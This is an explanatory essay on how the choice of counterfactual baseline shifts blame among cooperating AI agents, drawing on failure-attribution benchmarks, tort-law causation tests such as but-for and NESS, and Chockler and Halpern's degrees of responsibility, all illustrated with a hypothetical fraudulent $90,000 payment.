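# How the choice of counterfactual baseline changes the blame assigned to cooperating AI agents

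## Blame among AI agents and the comparison behind it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions such as searching files, running other software, writing messages and sending orders. In a multi-agent system, several agents share one task. When the system causes harm, the people who run it and the people harmed want to know how much each agent contributed. The main methods compare what happened with what would have happened if an agent had behaved differently. That alternative behavior is the counterfactual baseline. There is usually more than one available baseline, and changing it can shift blame from one agent to another or remove it entirely.

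Cooperating agents often work in a chain. A planner splits the task into parts, workers carry them out, a checker reviews the results, and an executor acts on them, for example by making a payment or changing a database. Each agent works from text that earlier agents wrote, so early mistakes pass to later agents. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 opened an irrelevant web page. The later steps were attempts to recover, which also failed. Such later errors can be easier to spot than the one that caused them.

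Harm from such a chain rarely has a single source. Where there is a checker, a worker's mistake normally does damage only if the checker misses it, so when damage occurs, at least two agents have usually erred. Sometimes the problem lies in the handover between agents or in how an engineer put the system together. MAST, a study of more than 1,600 records of multi-agent runs, sorted the failures into 14 kinds. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) summarises MAST's results as showing that coordination breakdowns and poor system design did as much harm as the errors of individual models.

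The word "blame" covers causal involvement, fault and legal liability. An agent is causally involved in a harm if its conduct contributed to it, and at fault if it breached its assigned duties. Either can occur without the other. A worker that faithfully passes on a false figure is involved without being at fault, and a checker that skips its check on a valid payment is at fault although no harm follows. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) builds this separation into a system for auditing multi-agent accidents. For each agent, the system reports which duties applied, which the agent breached, whether the breach changed the outcome, and what the outcome cost. Legal liability concerns who has to pay. An AI agent has no money and no standing in court, so liability falls on people and companies, such as the software vendor or the business that deployed the agent.

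### The payment case

In a hypothetical case, a company pays its suppliers through a multi-agent system. A fraudster sends an invoice in a real supplier's name but lists his own bank account. Two lookup agents, A and B, work separately, and each wrongly confirms that the account belongs to the supplier. The system needs only one confirmation to accept the account. A third agent, C, has a duty to reject payments to the wrong account, but it reviews this payment and approves it. Ordinary payment software automatically pays any accepted account unless C has rejected the payment, so the company loses $90,000.

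Let A stand for "agent A confirms the account", B for "agent B confirms the account", and C for "the payment gets past the check". Then

loss = (A or B) and C.

If 1 means true and 0 means false, the same rule is loss = max(A, B) × C × $90,000. In the actual events, A, B and C all equal 1. The rule also gives what the loss would have been if any of them were different.

| Change to the actual events | Does the company lose the $90,000? |
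|---|---|
| A refuses to confirm | Yes, on B's confirmation |
| B refuses to confirm | Yes, on A's confirmation |
| A and B both refuse | No |
| C rejects the payment | No |
| C is absent from the system | Yes, because nothing rejects the payment |

Changing A or B alone makes no difference. But the fraud required at least one of their confirmations, so it would be odd to conclude that the lookups had nothing to do with the loss.

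C's case is different because the question of whether the company would have kept its money "had C behaved differently" has two meanings. The removal baseline compares what happened with what would have happened without the agent. The account already had its confirmations, so the payment software would still have paid, and C made no difference. The duty-compliant baseline compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had done what its duties required. In that case the company would have kept its money, so C made a difference of $90,000.

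The two baselines give different answers from the same facts. The removal baseline measures what the company gained or lost by having this checker, and since C approved the payment, the company ended up where it would have been with no checker. The duty-compliant baseline measures how much the company lost through C's mistake. The removal result also depends on how the payment software was built. If the software had needed C's explicit approval before paying, a system without C would have paid nothing, and C would have made the full difference on both baselines.

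### Harms with more than one cause

A and B in the payment case illustrate a wider difficulty that takes several forms. An agent is redundant if another agent would have supplied its contribution anyway. For example, a research agent copies a false sales figure from a web page into a report. The system also has a backup agent that goes to the same page whenever the research agent returns nothing. The backup never ran, but the false figure would have reached the report even without the research agent.

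Overdetermination means that more than one sufficient cause was present and took effect. For example, two maintenance agents send a shutdown command to the same server at the same moment, and either command alone would have taken it offline. The payment case is also overdetermined, because both confirmations arrived and, given C's approval, each was enough.

In preemption, one cause brings about a harm before a second cause, which would also have brought it about, can take effect. For example, one agent deletes a customer database at noon. A second agent, which had scheduled the same deletion for 12:05, finds nothing left to delete. Most people would say the noon deletion caused the loss and the later one was harmless, even though the database would have survived only five more minutes without the first agent.

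An omission is a failure to do something. For example, a supervising agent receives a signal that a robot arm is moving towards a worker and never sends the order to halt. The log contains no harmful action by the supervisor, so an investigator has to know what the supervisor should have done to recognize the omission.

Failures by omission may be common. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied 596 failed runs in which an agent served simulated airline and retail customers. They replayed each run to find the earliest action after which the customer's goal was out of reach. They found such an action in 66 runs (11%). In the rest, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the goal was still reachable. Each run involved a single agent, so the proportion could be quite different in teams.

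### Three families of method

The but-for test, the law's usual starting point, counts conduct as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The result is yes or no. Under this test, neither A nor B counts as a cause, because either confirmation was enough for the harm to happen. Lawyers have devised several ways to handle such cases.

Graded causal responsibility replaces a yes-or-no answer with a number. In the version by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, an agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the agent's conduct decisive. A's confirmation becomes decisive if B withholds its own, so k is 1 and A's degree is 1/2. The calculation uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. The rule for the $90,000 loss is a very small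 model of this kind.

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, divides a total among agents. One starts with every agent on its baseline, switches the agents to their actual conduct one at a time, and notes how much the loss rises at each switch. An agent's Shapley value is the average rise in loss when it switches, taken over all possible orders. In the payment case, the shares add up to $90,000 if the company would have lost nothing with every agent on its baseline.

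### Failure attribution and the single culprit

Engineers came to the problem through debugging. Failure attribution, the task of finding which agent and which step caused a multi-agent system to fail, emerged as a research field for language-model agents in 2025. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced a benchmark, Who&When, with logs of 184 failures from 127 systems. Of these logs, 126 come from teams that a program assembled and average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and average 51.6 steps. Human experts labeled each log with one responsible agent and one decisive step.

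Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the definition out formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For each step i, imagine the run that would have followed had the agent acted correctly at that step. The step is a decisive error if Z is 0 for the imagined run. Where several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest:

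i* = the smallest i for which Z(run with step i corrected) = 0.

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step i*. The experts who labelled Who&When read the logs to judge what a correction would have achieved, without rerunning the systems.

This definition uses a correct action as its baseline. In the payment case, correcting only A's step or only B's would not prevent the loss, because the other agent's confirmation would remain. Correcting C's step would prevent it, so C is the only culprit. If the definition instead compared each agent's conduct with the agent's absence, no agent in this case would qualify. In a version of the system with no checker, where either A's or B's confirmation is enough to release the payment, no single correction prevents the loss, so there is no decisive error under the definition even though the money was stolen. Researchers have since proposed different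 rules for such cases.

Even with one culprit per failure, the task has proved hard. A typical method prompts a language model with the log to identify the responsible agent and step. The best accuracy in the 2025 study was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. Agent accuracy is higher partly because one agent may take many steps, so a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent. By Liao and colleagues' figures, random guessing finds the step 19.1% of the time on the short logs, while the three prompting methods from the original study found it only 15.9% to 17.8% of the time without access to the correct answer to the task.

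Newer methods do much better. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of 72.3% for agents and 50.0% for steps across all 184 failures. Its method trains a filter on successful runs that picks out the fifth of the steps that look least like normal behaviour. A language model then receives only those steps and their immediate neighbours in the chain. On the long logs, though, step accuracy was only 31.0%. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) reports 69.6% and 46.2% with the model Claude Sonnet 5.5. It outperformed the five rival methods rerun in the same set-up, but the filter method was not among them.

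Such scores depend a good deal on the set-up. Liao and colleagues list the method from *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) as identifying the responsible agent in 72.4% of the long logs. When Luo and colleagues reran it with two other language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, it scored 55.2% and 56.9%, even though they supplied the correct answer to each task. So a gap of a few points between papers means little. The best methods on this benchmark get roughly half of the steps right.

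Reported accuracy is much higher on *Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor to Who&When. Its 12,326 failures were produced by replaying the start of a successful run and then injecting an error, so the culprit is known in each case. *ReCast* (2026) reports 91.4% step accuracy on the text cases in this collection, after training on other cases from it. The same method, trained on different data, gets 45.4% on the short logs of the original Who&When and 33.3% on the long ones. However, *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that in two of the agent systems in the new collection, a simple classifier given only the reasoning from a single step at a time picks out the faulty step in 95% to 100% of cases. The injected errors leave recognisable traces in the wording, and a method can score well by learning those traces without working out why the run failed.

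The labels are disputable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, had experts label 220 failures independently before discussing them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the experts scored 0.72 on which agent was to blame and 0.64 on which step. The researchers also judge that for at least 21% of the failures in Who&When, nobody could reliably identify the culprit from the published logs, which contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received.

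Fuller logs would settle some of those cases, but probably not all. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark that keeps several annotators' views side by side, on the grounds that experts can reasonably disagree about which steps caused a failure when they have different assumptions about how the agents should have done the task. Two experts can agree on everything in the log and still blame different agents, because each compares the run with a different idea of what the agents should have done.

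## The but-for test in tort law and its repairs

Judges have long had to choose what to compare a defendant's conduct with. The choice is fairly settled in negligence, the part of tort law that lets people claim compensation for harm from another person's lack of reasonable care. The court compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful. That hypothetical scenario is the duty-compliant baseline.

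### Correcting the breach

A court applying the but-for test first identifies the breach, meaning the respect in which the defendant's conduct fell short of the duty. It then replaces the breach with lawful conduct, leaving everything else as it was. Finally, it asks whether the harm would still have followed. If so, the breach was not a cause and the claim normally fails. As Robertson (2009) describes this last step, the court asks only whether lawful conduct would probably have avoided the injury.

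The standard English example is *Barnett v Chelsea & Kensington Hospital Management Committee*. Three night watchmen came to a hospital on the morning of 1 January 1966, vomiting after drinking tea. The doctor on duty did not see them and told a nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died about five hours later of arsenic poisoning. The judge found that the hospital had breached its duty but was not liable for the death. He compared what happened with what would have happened if the hospital had taken ordinary care. Even if the doctor had admitted Barnett, there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time.

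To apply the but-for test, the court imagines the defendant acting without the wrongful part of the conduct. The law professor Richard Wright (2001), in *Once More into the Bramble Bush*, gives the example of a speeding driver, whose breach is the excess speed and not the driving. In an invented case, a car doing 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone hits a child. The car needs 36 metres to stop from 40 and 23 metres to stop from 30. If the child stepped out 30 metres ahead, a driver at the limit would have stopped in time, so the speeding is a but-for cause of the collision. If the child stepped out 15 metres ahead, the car would have hit the child at either speed, so the speeding is not a but-for cause. If the court instead imagined the driver absent, there would be no collision at either distance, and the test would give the same answer whatever the car's speed.

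A few American scholars wanted courts to test the defendant's conduct as a whole. Courts would then filter out bad claims at a later stage, by asking whether the harm was of the kind that made the conduct risky. Wright reports that courts have clearly rejected this approach. German law is closer to it. According to Wright and Puppe (2016), in *Causation*, a German claimant may start by proving that the whole conduct caused the injury, but the defendant can then avoid liability by proving that the wrongful part of the conduct did not.

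Lawful conduct can take more than one form. Wright and Puppe ask how fast the speeding driver would have been going if he had not been speeding, or whether he would have been playing golf instead. Courts change only the breach, so the imagined driver is on the same road at the same moment, at a lawful speed. They ignore the different history that a lawful speed would have needed, such as an earlier start or a calmer driver.

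In practice, the claimant proposes the correction, which lawyers call an untaken precaution. It is a step that the defendant could have taken but did not. *The (Hidden) Risk of Opportunistic Precautions* (Guttel, 2007) quotes the legal scholar Bruce Chapman, who sets two conditions. The precaution would have prevented the injury, and it was reasonable to require it. *Marginal Causation and Injurer Shirking* (Grady, 2015) explains that, for the first condition, the claimant must show that prevention was more likely than not. A more drastic precaution would prevent more injuries, but it is harder to defend as reasonable. For example, a hospital that gave arsenic antidote to every vomiting patient on arrival might have saved Barnett, but a court would probably not require that.

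So the description of the breach can decide the case. In the payment case, correcting C's breach means rejecting the payment, which saves the company's money. Now suppose that C's only duty was to compare the account number on the invoice with the number that A and B had confirmed, and that C approved the payment without doing so. The two numbers matched, so a careful C would also have approved the payment, and C's breach, like the hospital's, is not a but-for cause. C's output and the company's loss are the same in both versions, but C's duty is different.

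### Two fires

Comparing the defendant with a careful person does not help when something else would have done the same damage. In the usual example, two people each carelessly start a fire, and the fires merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. If either person had been careful, the other's fire would still have burned it down. Neither person's carelessness is a but-for cause, so on a strict reading of the test, the owner can recover nothing from either of them.

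American courts rejected this. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a Minnesota court upheld a railway's liability because its fire had been a "material element" in the destruction of the claimant's property. The claimant did not have to prove that the railway's fire would have been enough alone, and probably could not have. Wright and Puppe say that lawyers often wrongly cite *Anderson* as a case of two sufficient fires. In *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927), a Wisconsin court held a railway liable after its fire had joined another of unknown origin. Wright and Puppe place *Kingston* among the decisions that treat conduct as a cause if it was either necessary for the harm or sufficient without the competing cause.

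A and B, whose confirmations were each enough without the other, stand in the same position as the two fires.

One way to save the but-for test is to describe the harm in more detail. If the harm is "the destruction of the house by two fires", both fires were necessary for it. Wright and Puppe object that this description assumes what the test is supposed to establish. The same method would make the victim's hat a cause if the injury were described as "an injury to a person wearing a hat". In the payment case, the company is complaining about the loss of $90,000, not about whether the record shows one confirmation or two.

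Adding only the time of the harm is less arbitrary, and it can work for preemption. If one agent deletes a database at noon and another would have deleted it at 12:05, the first is a but-for cause of the loss at noon. But the actual cause is not always the faster one. In a well-known puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water and a second enemy, unaware of the poison, empties the canteen. The traveller dies of thirst, perhaps later than the poison would have killed him.

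Another way is to test the competing causes as a group. Under a formula used by German lawyers, each of several conditions is a cause if removing them all together would have prevented the harm but removing any one alone would not. A and B qualify, but so does any irrelevant condition added to the group. Suppose a fourth agent emailed the lunch menu to the staff that morning. Removing A, B and the menu agent together would have prevented the loss, and removing any one of them alone would not. Wright and Puppe also point out that the formula treats preempted causes like real ones, so the 12:05 deletion would count too.

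### The substantial-factor test

Many American courts began asking instead whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in producing the harm. Jeremiah Smith had proposed the phrase in 1911 and 1912 for a different purpose. By Wright's account, Smith accepted the but-for test for causation, apart from an exception for simultaneous sufficient causes, and wanted a rule for how far responsibility should extend. The American Law Institute adopted the phrase in its *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law on which many American courts rely. The first edition came out in 1934 and the second in 1965.

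In the *Restatement*, "substantial factor" covered both causation and responsibility. The listed considerations included how many other factors had contributed, whether the defendant had set a continuously active force in motion, and how much time had passed. According to a comment, "cause" had its popular sense, "in which there always lurks the idea of responsibility". A juror who decides that conduct was a substantial factor may therefore be making a finding of fact, a judgment about blame, or both.

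The substantial-factor test allows a jury to hold both fire-starters responsible, and it would allow the same for A and B, but it gives the jury no method for deciding. One jury could choose A because A confirmed first, and another could choose C because C had the last chance to stop the payment. The torts scholar Dan Dobbs called the test "not so much a test as an incantation". In 1991 the California Supreme Court approved an instruction that defined a legal cause as a cause that is a substantial factor in bringing about the injury, which leaves the word "cause" unexplained. Some defenders would keep the phrase "substantial factor" only for harms with several sufficient causes. Wright replies that jurors in those cases would do better with a direct question about sufficiency.

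### Multiple sufficient causes

The third *Restatement*, published in 2010, separates factual causation from the scope of liability. It makes the but-for test the general rule and adds section 27 for harms with multiple sufficient causes. Under that section, each of several acts is a factual cause if it would have been a but-for cause of the harm at the same time without the others.

To apply the section to A, one imagines that B did not confirm the account. A's confirmation then becomes necessary for the loss. The same goes for B, so the section gives the result that most people would want. (Its text is limited to physical harm, so it would reach a stolen $90,000 only by analogy.)

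Suppose the system required two confirmations and had three lookup agents, all of which wrongly confirmed the account. No single agent's confirmation was necessary, since the other two were enough. Nor would any one of them have been a but-for cause if the other two had been absent, because one confirmation would not have met the requirement. Read literally, section 27 therefore does not cover any of the three agents.

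Preemption is also a problem. Had the noon deletion not happened, the 12:05 deletion would have destroyed the database. The words "at the same time" might exclude the later deletion, but Wright and Puppe find them ambiguous and conclude that the section would count preempted causes as causes. The *Restatement*'s comments return such cases to the but-for test to avoid this result, but the noon deletion fails that test too.

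### The NESS test

The comments to section 27 draw on a more general idea that the section's text does not quite capture. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set it out in 1959. Wright revised it in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985) and named it NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Ingeborg Puppe had reached much the same position in Germany in 1980 without knowing of Hart and Honoré's work.

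Take a set S of conditions that actually held. Conduct x is a cause of the harm if, for some such S that includes x,

S is sufficient for the harm, and S without x is not sufficient.

The but-for test requires x to be necessary given everything else that happened, while NESS requires x to be necessary only within some set of actual conditions that is sufficient for the outcome. For the merged fires, one such set contains the first fire, the house, the oxygen and the dry fuel between the fire and the house. This set is enough to destroy the house, but not without the fire. A second set contains the other fire instead, so both fires are causes.

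Two sets matter in the payment case, and each also includes background conditions, such as money in the company's account and payment software that was running.

- The first set contains A's confirmation and C's failure to reject the payment. Without the confirmation, nothing in the set makes the system accept the account. Without C's failure, nothing in it rules out a rejection.
- The second set contains B's confirmation and C's failure to reject the payment, and the same reasoning applies.

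A passes NESS because of the first set, B because of the second, and C because of either. With careful conduct as the baseline, only C is a but-for cause, but all three agents pass NESS. The three lookup agents that each gave a confirmation when only two were needed also pass, because each can be paired with one of the others in a sufficient set that leaves out the third.

Wright and Puppe present the test as an inquiry into what actually happened, with no imagined alternative. But the court must still choose how to describe C's conduct, and that choice works like the choice of a baseline. If the court describes the conduct as failing to reject the payment, C passes the test. If it describes the conduct as taking part in the system, C fails, because a set containing a confirmation and the absence of a rejection is sufficient without C's presence. The first description corresponds to the duty-compliant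 baseline and the second to the removal baseline. Wright would choose the first, because he holds that every causal test should concern the wrongful aspect of the conduct.

### Objections to NESS

Fumerton and Kress (2001), in *Causation and the Law*, think NESS improves on the but-for test but find gaps in it. One of their objections is purely logical. Suppose that N, a set of conditions sufficient for a house fire, held, and that the owner was wearing a blue shirt. Then it is also a fact, though a contrived one, that either the shirt was not blue or N held. This fact does not by itself guarantee a fire, but combined with the fact that the shirt was blue, it implies that N held and that the house burned. The shirt's color is then a necessary element of a sufficient set, so NESS counts it as a cause. Fumerton and Kress suggest excluding any set whose compound facts contain a part that is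 already sufficient. That seems enough for practical purposes, since nobody investigating a real loss would include such a contrived fact.

Their objection about preemption is more serious. Suppose someone drinks a lethal poison with no antidote, and an attacker beheads her before it takes effect. Given the laws of nature, the poison guaranteed her death within hours. If "sufficient" means "guarantees the result", the poison is part of a sufficient set and counts as a cause of her death, even though the beheading killed her. Wright replies that a set is sufficient only if every condition for that way of producing the harm was actually present. Death by poisoning requires the victim to be alive when the poison takes effect, and she was already dead. The 12:05 deletion likewise needed a database that still existed.

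Fumerton and Kress object that this replaces ordinary sufficiency with "causal sufficiency", and that defining cause in terms of causal sufficiency risks circularity. Wright and Puppe disagree, arguing that people learn causal laws by observing nature and that the test is whether all the conditions in such a law were met on the occasion. That still leaves open what makes a law causal, since a falling barometer can reliably precede a storm without causing it. This is usually less of a problem for software, because engineers can often tell from the code and the log which process ran to completion and which had nothing left to do.

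NESS also seems to require a world in which conditions guarantee results. Fumerton and Kress doubt that it can handle chance, but Wright and Puppe reply that their account still applies in a world that is only partly a matter of chance. AI agents involve a good deal of chance. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list instability among the flaws of agents built on language models, whose behaviour can vary between trials with the same prompt. In the payment case the last step is ordinary software, so the problem does not arise. If a language model had released the money, and would have done so only nine times in ten, the confirmations and C's approval would not have guaranteed the loss. An investigator could make the set of conditions sufficient again by adding the model's actual decision, which would then be one more cause.

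Even the two leading supporters of the test disagree about how one may describe unequal contributions. Suppose that an account needs two points for acceptance, and that A's confirmation is worth two points and B's one. A's confirmation was both necessary and sufficient for acceptance, while B's was neither. Wright would still count B as a cause. He describes A's contribution as "at least one point", and a set with that description needs B's point to reach two. He argues that it cannot matter which source supplied which part of the total. Puppe rejects this redescription, so for her B is not a cause.

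Wright and Puppe concede that the test may be too complex for a jury to apply directly, especially when nobody knows how large each contribution was, as in *Anderson*. Under Wright's simpler version, conduct counts as a cause if it was part of a causal process that ran to completion, even if there was more of some ingredient than the process needed. Puppe objects that this version no longer applies the test directly to the individual case.

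Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept NESS, his own theory, and that courts increasingly do so once they know of it. His report has some independent support from *June v. Union Carbide* (2009), in which a US federal appeals court accepted the test but found that the claimants had not met it. The torts scholar Jane Stapleton agreed for decades on the need for NESS but has since moved away from it, as Wright recounts in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton*. The hardest cases for the test are still those in which several people each failed to prevent the same harm.

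### Two supreme courts

The choice between these tests still decides cases. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014) concerned Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user who died in 2010 after a binge that included heroin from the dealer Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a minimum sentence of 20 years if death "results from" the drug. Two medical experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death along with other drugs, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without the heroin. The trial judge told the jury that a contribution was enough, and Burrage received 20 years.

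The Supreme Court reversed the conviction on that charge, holding that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation. In the Court's baseball example, a 1–0 win results from the first batter's home run, but people would not say that about a 5–2 win. The Court rejected the government's version of the grouping rule, under which the heroin would count because it was part of a mixture that was itself a but-for cause. It also rejected the substantial-factor test as too vague for a criminal trial, since it is unclear whether a drug would have to make death 50%, 15% or only 5% more likely to be a substantial factor.

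Seven years later, in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court instead accepted causes that fail the but-for test. Some businesses had insurance against losses from any occurrence of a notifiable disease within a given distance of their premises, typically 25 miles. They claimed for losses from the government's COVID-19 restrictions. The insurers argued that the local cases failed the but-for test because the cases elsewhere would have led to the same restrictions without them. The court held that every case in the country by the date of a restriction was an equally effective cause of it. It reasoned that each event in a series can be a cause of a result even if none was necessary or sufficient on its own. One case within the area was therefore enough for a claim.

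The decisions conflict less than they seem to, because the US judges were interpreting a criminal statute, where doubts favour the defendant, and the British judges were interpreting insurance contracts. Neither case was about negligence. Wright and Puppe still count *Burrage* among the decisions that wrongly deny causation.

*Burrage* would not settle whether A and B are causes. Given C's approval, either confirmation was sufficient, and the Court left open the rule for independently sufficient causes because no expert had said that the heroin alone would have killed Banka. In the system with three lookup agents and two required confirmations, no single confirmation was necessary or sufficient. None of the three agents would be a cause under the reasoning in *Burrage*, but all of them would be under the reasoning in *Arch*.

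### The companies behind the agents

So far A, B and C have stood in for defendants, but liability falls on companies, not on agents. A court therefore has to examine the conduct of whoever developed, deployed or operated the agents. Gabison and Xian describe the main routes under US law. A person harmed by a defective product can sue any company in its supply chain. A company that delegates work to an agent may be liable for negligent selection if it chose the agent without reasonable inquiry, or for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent. Under vicarious liability, a company is liable for the wrongs of those who act for it. Software has features of both products and services, so it is not yet clear which route courts will prefer for AI agents.

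The court has a different breach to correct under each route. Suppose an outside firm runs the payment system for the company, and the company sues to recover its money.

| Alleged breach | Lawful conduct that the court imagines | Does the company still lose the $90,000? |
|---|---|---|
| A's developer sold a badly designed lookup agent | A has a sound design and refuses to confirm | Yes, on B's confirmation |
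| One developer sold both A and B, with the same design defect | Both have a sound design and refuse to confirm | No |
| The outside firm chose C without reasonable inquiry | The firm chooses a checking agent that rejects the payment | No |
| The outside firm had nobody review new bank details | An employee reviews the account before payment | Probably not, if the employee would have spotted the fraud |

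In the first two rows, the same agents make the same mistakes. With separate developers, correcting one company's design leaves the other agent's confirmation in place, so neither developer's breach is a but-for cause. With a single developer, correcting the design changes both agents at once, so the breach is a but-for cause and neither section 27 nor NESS is needed. Vicarious liability could bring the problem back if a court tested each agent's conduct separately, because neither lookup would then be a but-for cause, even with one company liable for both.

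The standard of care also changes, because careful conduct for C meant rejecting this payment, while for C's developer it means designing the checker with reasonable care. A reasonably designed checker will still miss some frauds. If such a checker would have caught 80% of invoices like this one, the developer's breach was probably a but-for cause of the loss. If it would have caught only 30%, the claim against the developer fails on causation, although C's own approval remains a but-for cause.

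## Degrees of causal responsibility in structural causal models

Courts use testimony and common sense to work out what would have happened otherwise. In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Judea Pearl began using equations to do this, and he and Joseph Halpern developed the method into a definition of causation that also covers harms with several sufficient causes. Like the legal tests, this definition gives yes-or-no answers, but Halpern and Hana Chockler then used it to measure each agent's degree of responsibility.

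### The payment case as equations

A structural causal model has two kinds of variable. Exogenous variables stand for whatever the model takes as given, and each endogenous variable has an equation that fixes its value from the values of others. In the payment case, one exogenous variable, U, can stand for the fraudster's invoice and everything else that led the three agents to act as they did. U determines A, B and C, which mean what they meant before, so C is 1 if the payment gets past the check. Two more equations complete the model:

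V = max(A, B), where V is 1 if the system accepts the account

L = V × C, where L is 1 if the company loses the $90,000

In the actual events, all five of these variables equal 1.

Each equals sign assigns the value on its right to the variable on its left, as in a computer program. If an engineer added the account to the accepted list by hand, V would become 1, but A and B would not change. To find out what would have happened if A had refused, we replace A's equation with A = 0, keep everything else the same and recompute. This replacement is called an intervention and is written [A ← 0]. V is still 1 because of B, so L is still 1. U never changes, so we don't have to explain why A refused, just as a court doesn't have to explain why the speeding driver would have kept to the limit.

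The equations alone do not determine what caused the loss. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) explains that the equations describe the results of every possible intervention, regardless of what actually happened. They would be the same on a day when nobody tried to steal anything.

### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005 to deal with a counterexample. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gave a simpler version. Let M be the model, u the actual value of U, and φ the outcome. A set of facts X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

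1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
2. There are alternative values x′ for X, and a set W of other variables with actual values w, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

The formula in condition 2 means that φ would not have happened if X had taken the values x′ while the variables in W stayed at their actual values. Halpern calls W, w and x′ together the witness. If W is empty, condition 2 is the ordinary but-for test. Condition 3 excludes irrelevant additions, such as the agent that emailed the lunch menu. A, B and the menu agent together meet condition 2, but they fail condition 3 because A and B meet condition 2 without the menu agent.

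C's conduct is a cause of the loss, with W empty. A's confirmation alone is not a cause, because the loss still happens if A refuses, whichever other variables are held at their actual values. A's and B's confirmations together are a cause, and Halpern calls each one "part of a cause". This distinguishes the payment case from a system that needs both confirmations, where each would be a cause by itself. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, A's and B's confirmations are separate causes, because W can take values it did not actually have, such as B = 0. Halpern proves that any part of a cause in the 2015 version is a cause in both older ones.

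The definition also covers the system with three lookup agents and two required confirmations, which the text of section 27 of the *Restatement* does not. Any two of the three confirmations form a cause, so each agent's confirmation is part of a cause.

W is most useful in cases of preemption. In the database example, let D₁ and D₂ be 1 if the first and second agents order the deletion, and let H₁ and H₂ be 1 if their orders actually delete something. Then H₁ = D₁, H₂ = D₂ × (1 − H₁), and the database is gone if either H₁ or H₂ is 1. H₂ was 0 because nothing was left to delete at 12:05. If one holds H₂ at 0 and sets D₁ to 0, the database survives, so the noon order is a cause. No choice of W makes the later order a cause, or even part of one, which matches what most people would say. In Halpern's version, two children throw rocks at a bottle.

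Halpern admits that he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one. He thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

### From causes to degrees

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004) begins with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, every voter is a cause of the victory under the 2001 definition, but each seems less responsible than if the vote had been 6–5. The paper defines an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is again the fewest other changes needed to make the agent's conduct decisive, or as 0 if the conduct is not a cause. At 6–5, each winning vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. At 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides first, so k is 5 and the degree is 1/6.

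In the payment case, A and B each have degree 1/2, while C's conduct is decisive as things stand, so its degree is 1.

These degrees add up to 2. They need not add up to 1, because the calculation measures separately, for each agent, how far the actual events were from a situation in which that agent decided the outcome. In the 6–5 election, the six winning voters' degrees add up to 6.

One advantage is that C cannot lower its degree by citing mistakes by A and B, because correct conduct by C would have saved the money however many other agents also made mistakes. The degrees are useful to engineers for a similar reason. Chockler and Halpern suggest them as a measure of fault tolerance, since a component with degree 1 can change the outcome without any other component changing.

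However, the degrees cannot be used directly to divide a loss among suppliers. If each agent's supplier paid its degree times the loss, the company would collect $180,000 on a loss of $90,000. Dividing each degree by the total would make the payments add up to the loss, and C's supplier would pay $45,000. But in the system with three lookups and two required confirmations, each lookup again has degree 1/2, so the total is 2.5. C's supplier would then pay only $36,000 for the same mistake, a reduction the definition does not justify.

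### Blame and what the agent knew

Degrees of responsibility assume full knowledge of the facts. Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for a different quantity, which depends on what the agent believed before it acted. List the situations that the agent considered possible, and give each one the probability that the agent gave it. The degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over those situations, weighted by probability:

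degree of blame = Σ (probability of situation) × (degree of responsibility in that situation).

In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has responsibility 1 for the prisoner's death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10 if all seem equally likely to have the live bullets.

Suppose the information available to agent A before it confirmed the account supported a 10% chance that the account was a fraudster's. Suppose also that C misses one fraud in five and B confirms a fraudulent account half the time. A's responsibility for the loss is 1/2 if B also confirms and 1 if B refuses. A's degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.015. If A had been certain that C would catch any fraud, its blame would be 0.

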